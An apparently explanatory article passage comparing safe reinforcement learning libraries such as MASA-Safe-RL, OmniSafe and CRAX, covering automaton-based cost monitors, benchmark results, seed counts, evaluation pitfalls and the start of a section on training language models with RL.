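| Step 4 | wet | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Step 5 | none | 3 | 3 | 1 |

At step 2 the robot is still on its first visit. The only edge out of state 1 requires a dry reading, and MASA-Safe-RL's *Source code for masa.common.ltl* keeps the automaton in its current state when no edge's condition holds. If the designer left out state 2 and drew two "wet" edges in a row, the automaton would count the second step of one visit as a second entry. Sensor noise can cause the same miscount even in the correct automaton. If the floor sensor reads "dry" for one step in the middle of the zone, the monitor records that the robot left and came back.

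In the last row, the robot has left the zone but still incurs a cost of 1, because state 3 has no edges leading out and every step that ends in a violation state has a cost of 1. If the second entry comes at step 30 of a 100-step shift, the monitor counts 71 unsafe steps. If it comes at step 99, the monitor counts 2. Training on this cost therefore penalizes a late second entry much less than an early one. The designer could add a non-violation state 4 that always follows state 3, so that each offending shift incurs the cost exactly once. But the library's `check` function uses only the final state of a recorded shift, so it would then report the shift as safe.

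MASA-Safe-RL's *Constraints* explains that the wrapper passes the first observation's labels to the monitor at `reset`. A robot that begins its shift in the wet zone has therefore used up its one visit before it moves.

The agent also needs the automaton's state, because the right action at the edge of the zone depends on whether the robot has been in before, which its sensors cannot detect. The wrapper described in MASA-Safe-RL's *Linear Temporal Logic (LTL) Safety Constraint* therefore adds the state to the observation, much as Sauté adds the remaining budget. This makes the learning problem larger. On a floor of 100 cells, the agent has 400 situations to learn about under the four-state rule, and would have 2,200 under a rule with 22 states.

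Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) had already written constraints as automata and added their states to what the agent sees. They also used these states to learn a denser cost signal, because an agent learns slowly when the cost appears only at the moment of violation. In MASA, the designer can supply such a signal by giving each state a number for how close it is to a violation. Without discounting, the cost at each step is the rise in this number. If state 0 has the value 0 and states 1 and 2 have the value 0.5, the agent receives a cost of 0.5 when it first leaves state 0 for state 1 or 2, before it breaks the rule.

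For some rules, no monitor of this kind can detect every violation. The documentation of Spot, a library that builds automata from logical formulas, gives the example of a light that must stay red until it turns green. If the light stays red forever, the monitor never reports a violation, because green could still come at the next step. "The robot must eventually return to its charger" has the same problem, which adding a deadline solves. In MASA-Safe-RL's *LTL Safety Colour Bomb*, a tutorial set in a grid world, one rule requires an agent that has touched a bomb to reach a medic within a limited time and stay there.

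MASA does not translate formulas into automata, so the user has to draw the automaton by hand or get it from another tool. A wrongly drawn edge changes the rule without causing an error.

### Where the cost appears

A library can deliver its safety signal in several ways, and they fail differently. In Safety-Gymnasium, `step` returns a sixth value, which stops a program that doesn't expect it at the first call, so the user finds the problem before a long training run. This extra value is a small exception to the developers' claims in the documentation that the library "exactly adheres" to Gymnasium's specification and that switching to it takes almost no effort.

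MASA puts all safety data in the `info` dictionary, as Safety Gym did with its cost. Existing programs keep running even if they never read the cost, which makes mistakes harder to notice. The library's own introductory example contains such a mistake. The sample loop in MASA's *Basic Usage* prints a warning when the entry "violated" is true and treats a missing entry as false. But the example uses the cost-budget monitor, which stores its flag under "violation", according to MASA-Safe-RL's *Constrained Markov Decision Process (CMDP)*. The loop would therefore print no warnings, however often the agent broke the rule.

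A reader who copies the example would first get an error because it imports `CumulativeCostEnv` but then calls `CumulativeConstraintEnv`, which does not exist in the program. The reader can fix the name in a minute, but Python gives no error for the wrong dictionary entry.

The same design hides other failures. MASA-Safe-RL's *Core Wrappers* states that the monitoring wrapper returns an empty dictionary if an error occurs while it reads the constraint's figures. A program that treats a missing cost as zero would then record the agent as perfectly safe when the monitor had failed. The labelling function in the introductory example returns no labels when it cannot read an observation, so a faulty sensor gives the same result as dry floor. A user can avoid part of the problem by reading entries with square brackets, as in `info["constraint"]["step"]["violation"]`, because Python raises an error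 if the entry is missing.

Deriving the cost from labels has its own drawbacks. MASA's developers compute labels from observations rather than the simulator's internal state, so the monitor can be used where that state is unknown, as in a real hospital, where no variable lists every wet tile. But the monitor misses whatever the sensors miss, such as a vase that falls behind the robot. Labels are also yes-or-no statements about the position after a step. A robot that crosses a narrow puddle within one step gets no "wet" label, and a quantity such as energy use must be divided into classes such as "low" and "high".

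MetaDrive, a driving simulator, takes the opposite approach. The developer of an environment writes a `cost_function` inside the environment, next to the `reward_function`. The cost function can use any data in the simulator, but changing the definition of safety means changing the environment, which MASA's first design goal rules out.

### What a wrapper leaves to the algorithm

MASA builds an environment from a stack of wrappers in a fixed order. The first sets the time limit, the second attaches labels, the third holds the constraint, and the last two record safety and reward figures. Labels must be attached before the constraint is added because the constraint reads them. If a user applies the constraint wrapper to an environment without labels, the program stops with a message that names the missing wrapper. Labels of the wrong type also cause an error.

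The stack measures an agent's safety, but improvements in safety come mostly from the training algorithm. MASA-Safe-RL's *Tabular Safe RL Baselines* shows this by running five variants of Q-learning on the same stack. Q-learning keeps a table of the future reward expected from each action.

| Algorithm | What it does with the cost |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | Records it and learns from reward alone |
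| Q-learning with a penalty | Subtracts a fixed multiple of it from the reward |
| LCRL | Treats a violation as if the worst reward continued forever |
| SEM | Learns separate tables for safety and uses them in choosing actions |
| RECREG | Learns the risk of each action and replaces risky ones |

For LCRL, if the worst reward per step is −1 and each later step counts 1% less than the one before, a violation has a value of −1/(1 − 0.99), or −100. Plain Q-learning receives the same cost signal as the other algorithms but does not use it, so wrapping an environment does not make an ordinary agent avoid violations.

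Wrappers work with any algorithm, and a wrapper that blocks actions or subtracts a penalty changes the agent's behaviour. A Lagrange multiplier is harder to add from outside, because the algorithm has to adjust it between batches of experience. MASA therefore also contains training code, including PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and CPO. Each algorithm adds maintenance work, and OmniSafe and SafePO already offer both of these algorithms.

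MASA only partly meets the fourth goal, clean integration with Gymnasium. It looks up environments in its own registry, so users have to register an existing Gymnasium environment again to use it with MASA's `make_env` function. According to MASA-Safe-RL's *Wrappers*, the tools for running several copies of an environment exchange plain Python lists, which is another convention for users to learn.

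### One event under several rules

OmniSafe is built mainly around the cost budget. MASA's developers write that their library "does not enforce a single notion of safety". It includes budgets, automata, limits on probability, and reach-avoid rules, which require the agent to reach a target without touching anything forbidden.

Whether an agent's behavior counts as a violation can depend on the choice of rule. In the grid world with bombs, one automaton forbids any contact with a bomb, while another allows contact but requires the agent to stay for one extra step before leaving. An agent that moves onto a bomb, waits one step and walks off breaks the first rule but satisfies the second, while one that walks off immediately breaks both.

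MASA-Safe-RL's *Constraints Tour* applies several rules to one short walk that ends on a forbidden blue cell. The walk exceeds both a cost budget of zero and a 10% limit on the share of unsafe steps. If the agent had reached the cell once in 20 steps, the share would have been about 5%, which is within the limit, but the walk would still have exceeded the budget.

This flexibility makes results harder to compare. An episode is marked "satisfied" under a budget if its total cost stayed within the limit, but under an automaton only if no step was unsafe. Two agents that both satisfy their constraint in 95% of episodes may therefore have met very different standards.

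Default settings add to the risk of confusion. The budget wrapper uses a dummy cost function if the user does not supply one, and a budget of 20 if the user does not set one. It flags a step as a violation only if the cost is at least 0.5, so a near miss with a cost of 0.1 never raises the flag, although 201 of them in a shift exceed the default budget.

### Testing the cost signal

A mistake in the cost signal affects every algorithm that trains on it, so the signal needs testing before training begins. MASA-Safe-RL's *Create a New Environment* shows how to write these tests for a small delivery task on four cells, one of which has a spill. The designer works out by hand what three short routes should produce, then checks that the program's output matches.

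| Route | Reward | Total cost | Within a budget of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down, then right, along the safe lane | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Right, then down, through the spill | 1 | 1 | No |
| Stay at the start until time runs out | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The first two routes earn the same reward, so a difference in cost can only come from the spill. The third confirms that the time limit ends the episode without being counted as a success or an accident. The tutorial recommends moving such checks into the library's test folder, where they can run again after every change.

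The trace of the wet-zone rule can become a test in the same way:

```python
from masa.common.ltl import dfa_to_costfn

def test_second_entry():
    cost = dfa_to_costfn(dfa)
    cost.reset()
    shift = [set(), {"wet"}, {"wet"}, set(), {"wet"}, set()]
    assert [cost(labels) for labels in shift] == [0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1]
```

This test would catch the missing state 2, because the third value would be 1. It would not catch a labelling function that writes "Wet" with a capital letter, because the test supplies the labels itself, so a second test has to start from observations.

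Environments with randomness also need a fixed seed, so that the same actions lead to the same result each time. In MASA-Safe-RL's tutorial *Labels, Costs, and Infos*, the agent reaches the blue cell with a cost of 1 after four moves down with seed 1, and reaches the goal after eight moves down and eight to the right with seed 4. Another of its tutorials, *Wrapper Stack*, builds one environment in two ways and checks that both give identical observations, rewards, labels and safety figures for the same seed. This check passes even if both versions share a mistake, so developers still need some values worked out by hand.

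The last kind of check, called a smoke test, confirms that the environment, constraint, algorithm and logging work together. MASA-Safe-RL's *First MASA Experiment* does this by training an agent for just 20 steps, far too few to learn anything. The developers warn against drawing conclusions about performance from such runs, and recommend longer training and several seeds for real experiments.

### Documentation, packaging and support

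MASA's documentation includes runnable notebooks, and Goodall and colleagues taught with the library at a conference tutorial on 26 May 2026. Teaching is a useful test of a prototype because newcomers try things its developers would not. Documentation falls out of date quickly while the code is changing. In January 2026, the contents list of MASA-Safe-RL included a multi-agent constraint based on alternating-time temporal logic. By June, a constrained Markov game had replaced it in the list shown with MASA-Safe-RL's *Environments*.

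Packaging lets others install research code with one command. Python developers usually publish on PyPI, the public package index. MASA's version 0.1.1 appeared there with a readme that still described installation from PyPI as "coming soon". Goodall and colleagues later withdrew that version, citing "bugs". Installers skip a withdrawn version unless a user requests it by number, so old experiments can still be repeated but new users do not install it by accident. On 20 May 2026, PyPI's page for MASA listed 0.2.2 as the current version, and 0.2.3 followed the same day.

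An automated build uploaded these versions through PyPI's trusted publishing, which verifies the project's build service and needs no stored password. This makes it harder for an attacker to publish a fake version, but it does not check whether the cost function is correct.

MASA, OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium all use the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, change and sell the software and includes a patent licence from the contributors. The software comes without any warranty, so a hospital that built its robot on one of these libraries would have to establish for itself that the robot was safe.

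While MASA is at an early stage, its developers ask users to email them instead of opening public issues. This is convenient for a small team, but users cannot see which bugs others have already found. OmniSafe's developers invite public issues and promise to answer within two or three working days.

### Depending on other people's software

Every library here depends on software that other people maintain, and changes to that software can break the library. The main example is the move from Gym to Gymnasium, which split the `done` flag in two. Maintainers cannot make this change by search and replace, because for each place where the old code ended an episode, they have to decide whether the task was over or time had run out. Seeding also moved from a separate call into `reset`, so old scripts that relied on that call for repeatable results need rewriting.

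OpenAI did not update Safety Gym for this transition. Ji and colleagues, working outside OpenAI, published Safety-Gymnasium as a new package instead. Users could continue their work, but they had to switch packages and could not assume that old and new results were comparable.

Version requirements also limit which tools a researcher can combine. MASA needs Python 3.10 or later, and its developers recommend 3.10. The *OmniSafe* readme, in a version from 2024 or later, lists Python 3.8, 3.9 and 3.10 on Linux as tested. Python 3.10 is therefore the only version both recommended for MASA and listed as tested for OmniSafe, and Python's developers scheduled its security fixes to end in October 2026. Other versions may work, but users would have to test them. MASA uses JAX for neural networks and OmniSafe uses PyTorch, so their training code is hard to combine, but MASA's wrappers do not depend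 on which of the two an agent uses.

### What downloads, stars and commits measure

A researcher choosing a library wants to know whether anyone else uses it and whether someone will fix its bugs, but the usual figures are poor evidence of either.

PyPI counts a download whenever a computer fetches a package file, so the count can be higher or lower than the number of users. Many projects download all their dependencies again each time they run automated tests. A project that runs its tests 20 times a day on three versions of Python can add 60 downloads a day, or 21,900 a year, without a new user. If one package requires another, installing the first adds a download to both. The count also misses some users, because a university can download a package once and share it with a hundred students. Two of the three installation routes in MASA's readme copy the code from GitHub, which PyPI does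 not count.

ClickPy, a site that charts PyPI downloads, breaks down Safety-Gymnasium's downloads by country, operating system, Python version and installer. This can show that one automated system caused a sudden rise, but not whether the library was used for a student's exercise or a factory robot.

People use GitHub stars to bookmark projects that look interesting and seldom remove them, so an abandoned library keeps most of its stars. The number of packages that depend on a library is better evidence of use, since a developer had to write code that calls the library, but the count leaves out private code and most research scripts.

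The date of the last change is a better guide to upkeep, though it needs some interpretation. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Safe-Multi-Agent-Isaac-Gym*, an index entry for a benchmark with several robots, its developers created the repository on 30 January 2022 and last changed it on 28 March 2023. It had gone nearly ten months without a change when the index checked on 19 January 2024. A finished library can go that long without needing one, but only if the software it depends on stays the same. In May 2026, by contrast, two versions of MASA were in circulation on one day, which is a sign of active work but also of an interface that users cannot yet rely on.

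A contributor count can also mislead, because ten people who each corrected a spelling mistake can't replace the one person who understands the training code if that person leaves. Alex Goodall and Omar Adalat primarily manage MASA, so its future depends heavily on these two researchers' plans.

Published studies are the most informative sign of research use because they specify the task and the algorithms. OmniSafe's readme lists six papers from 2023 and 2024 that used it. The developers add papers when authors contact them, so the actual number is probably higher. At least two studies from 2025, SafeOR-Gym and the multiplier tests by Spoor and colleagues, also used OmniSafe. MASA's known uses are the RECREG experiments and the tutorial, both from its developers' group.

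## How are these libraries evaluated, and what do the results show?

Published studies show that researchers use a library, but a popular library can still contain errors or produce unsafe agents. Evaluators can separately check four things: whether the code is correct, whether the method trains an agent that does its task within the budget, how much harm the agent does while it learns, and whether people other than the developers can use the library properly.

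### Checking the code against other libraries

An error in training code rarely stops the program. If a programmer reverses the sign in the Lagrange multiplier update, the penalty falls whenever the cost is too high, and the delivery robot learns to cross the wet floor on every trip. To catch such errors, developers compare their results with those of other implementations.

*OmniSafe* compares the library's versions of seven ordinary algorithms, all of which ignore cost, with versions from two established libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. The results on six simulated robots are mixed. With PPO, OmniSafe earned the most reward on four robots, and Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3 on one each. With TRPO, Stable-Baselines3 earned the most on four and OmniSafe on two.

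Some gaps are very large. With policy gradient, the simplest algorithm, the four-legged ant earned 2,769 points in OmniSafe and 145 in Tianshou. Two correct versions of one algorithm should score about the same under the same settings, so either the settings differed or one version has a fault. OmniSafe's developers note that Stable-Baselines3 used settings tailored to each robot, while OmniSafe used the same settings for all. The comparison is decent evidence that OmniSafe's basic algorithms can learn, but weak evidence that they are correct. It also leaves out the code that handles cost, so it would not have detected a reversed multiplier. For the safe algorithms, the developers rely on automated tests of the code and a comparison with the original papers' results.

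Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) made a stricter comparison for *JAXOLOTL*, which is a test suite for agents that follow instructions written in temporal logic, not a safety library. They rewrote six published algorithms and ran the old and new versions in the same environment, aiming to match the original scores rather than beat them. Every success rate came within 1.1% of the original.

OmniSafe's version of PPO-Lagrangian, a constrained algorithm, has since had a similar outside check. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Eindhoven University of Technology, includes its own version. Tomilin and colleagues trained the ant under a speed limit in both libraries, with ten seeds each. Both versions reached a reward close to 3,000, with costs oscillating around the budget of 25. CRAX's agent got there after about 1 million steps and OmniSafe's after 1.9 million,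 and Tomilin and colleagues point to differences in the simulated physics and the PPO code. Two teams working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, so the similar results are good evidence that OmniSafe implements this algorithm correctly, though only on one task.

A problem with a known best policy would be a harder test. The delivery robot's best policy makes 12 deliveries and 4 crossings per shift, so a correct implementation of PPO-Lagrangian should settle near both numbers.

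### Eight tasks and a trillion steps

CRAX is also the largest of these comparisons of safe training methods. It has eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty.

| Task | Robot in the main tests | What has a cost | Change from level 1 to level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Sphere | Touching obstacles, entering hazard zones | 12 hazards become 20 |
| Circle | Sphere | Leaving the permitted area, entering hazard zones | Area shrinks, 2 hazards appear |
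| Push | Sphere | Touching obstacles, entering hazard zones | The target for the block starts to move |
| Velocity | Humanoid | Exceeding a speed limit | 1.41 metres per second becomes 0.71 |
| Height | Humanoid | Rising above a height limit | 1.30 metres becomes 1.00 |
| Lift | Six-legged spider | Putting a restricted foot on the floor | 2 restricted feet become 4 |
| Pathway | Two-legged walker | Stepping into hazard zones, falling | Largest gap between hazards shrinks from 6 metres to 2 |
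| Reach | Two-part arm | Moving the arm over a hazard | 4 hazards become 10 |

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO, which ignores cost, and seven algorithms that take cost into account. Each run lasted 500 million steps, and each combination of algorithm, task and level had ten seeds, for a total of 1,920 runs and nearly a trillion steps. They measured the trained policies over 128 episodes and called a result safe if the average cost was below 25. Episodes last from 200 steps in the reaching task to 2,000 in the pushing task, so the same limit allows ten times as much cost per step in the reaching task.

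The table covers 24 settings, one for each task at each level. An algorithm wins a setting if it has the highest reward among the algorithms that were safe in that setting. The last column gives each algorithm's highest average cost in any setting.

| Algorithm | Wins | Safe settings | Highest average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 | 12% | 1,244.7 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 1 | 50% | 418.0 |
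| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 25.3 |
| PPO-PID | 1 | 79% | 26.5 |
| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 25% | 480.5 |
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 29.0 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 32.5 |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 36.3 |

No algorithm was best at everything. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in all but one setting but gave up a lot of reward. At the hardest level of the goal task, it earned 7.0 points, while P3O earned 56.0 and also stayed within the budget.

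The percentages exaggerate some differences, because a cost of 25.1 and a cost of 1,244.7 both count as unsafe. PPO-PID exceeded the cost limit in five settings, by at most 1.5. If costs up to 27.5 had counted as safe, PPO-PID would have passed in all 24 settings and P3O in 22. Such small excesses hardly matter for a minor hazard like a damp floor. With that higher limit, PPO with a fixed penalty would still have failed in half the settings, most of them by a wide margin.

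A win or a pass can also mean very little. At the hardest level of the lifting task, P3O won with a reward of 0.1 because every other safe agent earned 0.0. FOCOPS was safe at every level of the humanoid's speed task, but at the first level it earned 228 points, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. PPO passed three settings while ignoring cost, so passing those settings doesn't show that an algorithm can handle constraints.

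These rankings do not carry over to other test conditions. On OmniSafe's benchmark page, P3O stayed within the budget of 25 in only 4 of 14 tasks, and in none of the eight that involve driving to goals or pressing buttons. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within it in 8 of the 14. OmniSafe's runs lasted 10 million steps, a fiftieth as long as CRAX's, and the tasks and code also differ, so it is unclear which difference matters most. P3O's wins in CRAX are therefore not a good reason to choose it for runs of only 10 million steps.

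Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15 and 35. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased reward.

### Learning from images, and the speed of the simulator

In the main tests, the agents receive numbers such as joint positions and distances to hazards. Real robots often have only cameras, so Tomilin and colleagues trained four of the algorithms on 64-by-64-pixel images. In five of the eight tasks, no algorithm learned anything useful, not even PPO, which had no constraint to satisfy, so the problem there is learning from images in general. In the other three, every algorithm earned less reward from a camera on the robot than from the numbers, and even less from an outside camera. The constrained algorithms also stayed within the budget less reliably, so in these tasks using images affected safety as well.

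Experiments on this scale need a fast simulator. Safety-Gymnasium runs its simulations on ordinary processors, and its speed levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second in three tasks. CRAX runs both simulation and training on a graphics processor, and reached about 340,000 steps per second in one of those tasks and about a million in the other two. Safety-Gymnasium was faster when only a few copies of the environment ran at once. Tomilin and colleagues' full evaluation took two weeks on one high-end graphics processor, and they estimate that it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

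CRAX cannot represent every task that Safety-Gymnasium can, because its accelerated physics engine does not yet support some types of collision.

### A setting that reversed a ranking

PPO has a setting called the clip, which limits how far one update can change the probability of an action. CRAX's main results use a clip of 0.3, the default from an earlier library, Brax, where it suited walking robots without constraints. Tomilin and colleagues later tried smaller values in three tasks. The table shows the rewards in the easiest version of the pushing task, after 300 million steps with three seeds.

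| Algorithm | Clip of 0.3 | Clip of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 | 81.4 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 |
| FOCOPS (has no clip) | 50.3 | 50.3 |

FOCOPS ranked first with the larger clip and last with the smaller one. Costs stayed between 24.2 and 25.9 throughout, so the extra reward did not come from taking more risks. When Tomilin and colleagues tuned one of FOCOPS's settings, its reward rose to 71.2 in a longer run, still below the other three algorithms. There were only three seeds, but three algorithms improved by similar amounts, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

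In the main results, FOCOPS won the pushing task at all three levels. At least the first win was probably due more to a poor default setting for its competitors than to a better way of handling cost.

PPO-Sauté's poor record also depends on the penalty set for running out of budget. With the default of −1, its average cost in the goal task was 93.6 and its reward was 34.6. A penalty of −5 lowered the reward to 20.1 but left the cost at 92.8. A penalty of −20 cut the cost to 12.2, but the reward fell to −11.2, so the agent no longer did the task. Another value between −1 and −20 might have done better.

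Tomilin and colleagues tuned PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS on three tasks. Tuning rarely moved the cost far from the budget, but it often changed the reward by a factor of two or three. Published costs for these methods are therefore more reliable than published rewards, at least on these tasks.

### How many seeds are enough?

Each seed produces a somewhat different policy, so a published average is an estimate. A 95% confidence interval is a range that shows how uncertain the estimate is. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true average.

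Suppose three training runs of a robot end with average costs of 15, 20 and 25 per episode, against a budget of 25. Their mean is 20 and their standard deviation is 5. The half-width of the usual interval is

half-width = t × standard deviation / √(number of seeds)

where t is a factor from a statistical table. For three seeds t is 4.30, which gives a half-width of 12.4 and an interval from 7.6 to 32.4. The method's true average could easily be over the budget. With ten seeds and the same spread, t is 2.26 and the half-width is 3.6. The interval then runs from 16.4 to 23.6, all of it below 25.

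Tomilin and colleagues trained every algorithm with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each of the eight tasks. They expressed the half-width as a percentage of the mean and averaged it over rewards, costs, algorithms and tasks.

| Seeds | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 90% of the mean |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

The interval narrowed only slowly beyond five seeds. With ten, it was about 5% in the easiest tasks and 30% in the hardest, where an agent occasionally fails to learn anything useful. Small samples can also make results look more certain than they are. In the reaching and pushing tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

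Many of the results described so far come from only a few random seeds. The original Safety Gym experiments used three per task, and the tests of TempestPy's shields used five runs per setting. Safety Gym's overall averages pool 18 environments, so they are steadier than its result for any single task.

Testing on more episodes cannot replace training with more seeds. If a developer trains one robot and tests it for 10,000 shifts, the result describes that robot precisely but does not show how the next training run will turn out. Jackermeier and colleagues therefore count each trained policy as a single observation, however many tasks and episodes they test it on. Fast simulation makes the extra runs practical. For one of their algorithms, ten seeds took 8.2 minutes, compared with 14 hours using the original code.

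### What an average cost hides

Because a budget limits only the average cost, an agent can pass even if it causes serious harm in some episodes. For example, a robot with a cost of 0 in 90% of its episodes and 200 in the other 10% has an average cost of 20, so it passes with a budget of 25.

CRAX's results would not show such a robot, because PPO-Lagrangian's 96% is the share of settings in which the average cost was low enough, not the share of episodes without accidents.

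Published standard deviations sometimes give some indication of how high individual costs were. In an OmniSafe task where a car drives to a series of goals, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 21.72 with a standard deviation of 32.06. Since costs cannot be negative, at least one result must have been above 60 to produce such a large standard deviation with that average.

In their tests of SB-TRPO, Wagner and colleagues report the share of episodes with no violations, which they call the safety probability. They trained PPO-Lagrangian with a cost budget of zero on a one-legged hopping robot with a speed limit. Only 58% of episodes were free of violations, even though the average cost was just 2.9. The share had a standard deviation of 44 percentage points over five seeds, so some of the policies must have been safe almost all the time and others almost never.

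The safety probability also has a limitation, because it doesn't measure how severe violations are. In the goal task for the Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian kept 79% of episodes free of violations and had an average cost of 17, while SB-TRPO kept 68% free of violations and had an average cost of 18. TRPO-Lagrangian had fewer unsafe episodes, but their average cost was higher. Dividing each method's average cost by its share of unsafe episodes gives about 81 per unsafe episode for TRPO-Lagrangian and 56 for SB-TRPO.

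Wagner and colleagues also combine safety with success in a "safe reward", which counts the reward of any episode with a violation as zero. This works when rewards are positive, but if an episode's reward is negative, a violation raises it to zero. For example, PPO-Lagrangian's ordinary reward in the Point robot's pushing task was −0.47, while its safe reward was −0.29. Wagner and colleagues mark negative values in their results, which helps readers notice where this could happen.

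### Counting the harm done during training

All these figures describe finished policies and leave out violations during training. Tomilin and colleagues measure those violations by how far the cost exceeds the budget, averaged over all of training and divided by the budget. Training that never exceeds the budget scores 0. If the budget is 25 and the cost is 75 for the first fifth of training and 20 afterwards, the excess is 50 for a fifth of the time and 0 for the rest. That averages 10, and dividing by 25 gives a score of 0.4.

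They applied this measure to four algorithms on the easiest level of each task. P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods in five of the eight tasks, but had the most excess cost in every task except the circle task. On the humanoid's speed task, P3O scored above 1. An agent trained there for 500 million steps goes through at least 250,000 episodes, so that score amounts to more than 6 million units of cost above the budget, which a laboratory could accept only in simulation.

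In CRAX, PPO-PID had less excess cost than PPO-Lagrangian in every task where either one went over the cost budget. Spoor and colleagues had found that PID control went over budget more often than the ordinary update, but CRAX's proportional term is 100 times as strong as theirs in a 1,000-step episode. This difference is a likely reason for the conflicting results, although nobody has tested this directly.

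A table of final results would not have shown most of these violations. On the speed task, P3O, PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID all broke the budget during training but met it at the end. FOCOPS never broke it there, but it barely learned the task.

Tomilin and colleagues also tried teaching the task first and the limits second. They trained ordinary PPO for half the steps at the hardest level, then switched to a safe algorithm. This helped the two-legged walker, which had been too cautious when it learned both at once. In the reaching task, every algorithm except FOCOPS exceeded the budget after the switch. The approach also permits unlimited violations in the first half of training, so it suits only simulators.

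### One task and no baseline

CRAX's developers had the computing power for a thorough evaluation, but the developers of many small libraries do not. A small evaluation can still be informative if it is well designed. *SafeRL-Lite* (Mishra, Phung and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problems that can arise. It presents a Python library that wraps an environment to block unsafe actions and adds tools that estimate which inputs influenced a decision.

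They tested it on CartPole, a standard task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They added a speed limit of 0.5 for the cart and trained one type of agent, a deep Q-network, for 200 episodes. They report no results for an agent without the wrapper and do not state how many random seeds they used. They list total reward among their measures but give no figures for it.

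The missing rewards make the main result hard to interpret. Mishra and colleagues report that violations per episode fell during training. But an episode of CartPole ends when the pole falls, so an agent that drops the pole after ten steps can break the speed limit at most ten times. The rewards count the steps the pole stayed up, so without them a reader cannot tell whether violations fell because the agent kept to the speed limit more often or because it dropped the pole sooner.

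The wrapper's published rule has a more basic problem. It allows an action if a constraint function C, which depends on the current state and the action, is at most 0. Otherwise it picks the action with the smallest violation. For the speed limit, the constraint is

C = |current speed| − 0.5

and the action does not appear in it. In standard CartPole, one push changes the cart's speed by about 0.2. The table shows what the rule computes, and what it would compute if C used the speed after the push.

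| Speed now | Push | C from current speed | C from speed after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to the right | Right | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 to the right | Left | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 0.6 to the right | Right | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 to the right | Left | 0.1 | −0.1 |

At a speed of 0.4, the published rule allows a push to the right that takes the cart over the limit. At 0.6, it detects the violation but gives both pushes the same value, so it can't identify the one that slows the cart. The version in the last column would choose correctly in both cases. The software may compute the constraint differently from the formula in the paper, in which case the paper does not describe what Mishra and colleagues tested.

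Mishra and colleagues conclude that agents can learn policies with "zero violations" because the wrapper enforces the constraint. But they report frequent violations at first and consistently safe actions only by episode 150. If the wrapper had enforced the speed limit, there would have been almost no violations from the first episode onward. The pattern fits an agent that learns from the penalty, which the wrapper can also subtract from the reward. Separating the effect of the penalty from that of replacing actions would require four groups of agents: with neither mechanism, with the penalty only, with replacement only, and with both. CartPole is small enough to run all four on a laptop with ten seeds each.

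The explanations raise a similar doubt. Mishra and colleagues identify input 0 as the pole's angle and report that it dominates the agent's decisions. In standard CartPole, input 0 is the cart's position, which they rank as least important. Unless the library reorders the inputs, some of the labels are wrong.

### Can other people use it?

Developers often describe their libraries as easy to use. Mishra and colleagues promise "a minimal learning curve", and OmniSafe's developers write that their documentation helps novices grasp the algorithms quickly. They support these claims with descriptions of features such as tutorials, short commands and compatible interfaces. Neither the CRAX paper nor the SafeRL-Lite paper reports a user study, in which researchers observe people using the software.

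Such a study need not be large. A researcher could ask ten programmers who have never used the library to add the wet-floor rule to the delivery robot, then record how long each takes and whether the resulting cost is correct. Correctness matters more for safety, because a programmer may finish quickly and never notice that the monitor is off. The study could catch mistakes like the one in MASA's introductory example, which checks for a warning under the wrong name.

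Successful use by outsiders is the next best evidence. Tomilin and colleagues ran OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian with its default settings and got a sensible result, so at least one other research group could operate it. But they are specialists who had written their own version of the same algorithm, so their success is only weak evidence that a hospital's software team could do the same.

### A checklist for a new library

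- Have the developers tested the cost signal and the constrained algorithms on a problem with a known answer, or compared them with independent code?
- Do the results include an agent without the safety mechanism, and did the developers tune every method with equal care?
- Are there at least five seeds, or ten for hard tasks, with confidence intervals for cost as well as reward?
- Does each cost appear next to a reward, so that an agent that does nothing cannot pass as a good one?
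- How many episodes had no violation, and how bad were the worst ones?
- Do the counts include violations during training?
- For a wrapper or shield, does its check depend on the action, and does it work from the first episode?
- Has anyone outside the team reproduced a result, and has anyone measured the mistakes that new users make?

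## What do open-source tools offer when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

To train a language model under a limit on unsafe output, developers need a way to score how unsafe its output is. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, uses a second trained model for this. TRL, a general-purpose training library, requires users to supply their own scoring method.

### What counts as an action

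Suppose the hospital's programmers ask a language model to repair the delivery robot's route-planning code. The model is the policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

| Term | Delivery robot | Model that answers | Model that uses tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Sensor readings | The prompt and the response so far | The same, plus the results of tools |
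| Action | Drive, turn or wait | The next token | The next token; some tokens form a command |
| Episode | One shift | One response | All turns until the task ends |
| Reward | Points per parcel | A score for the response | Usually a score for the final result |

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and software, develops TRL. According to its *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, a training episode with tools begins with `reset`, as in Gymnasium. The model then writes text that may contain a command such as `run_tests`. The trainer runs the command, adds the result to the text and lets the model continue. This repeats until the model stops calling tools or reaches a token limit. A reward function then scores the episode.

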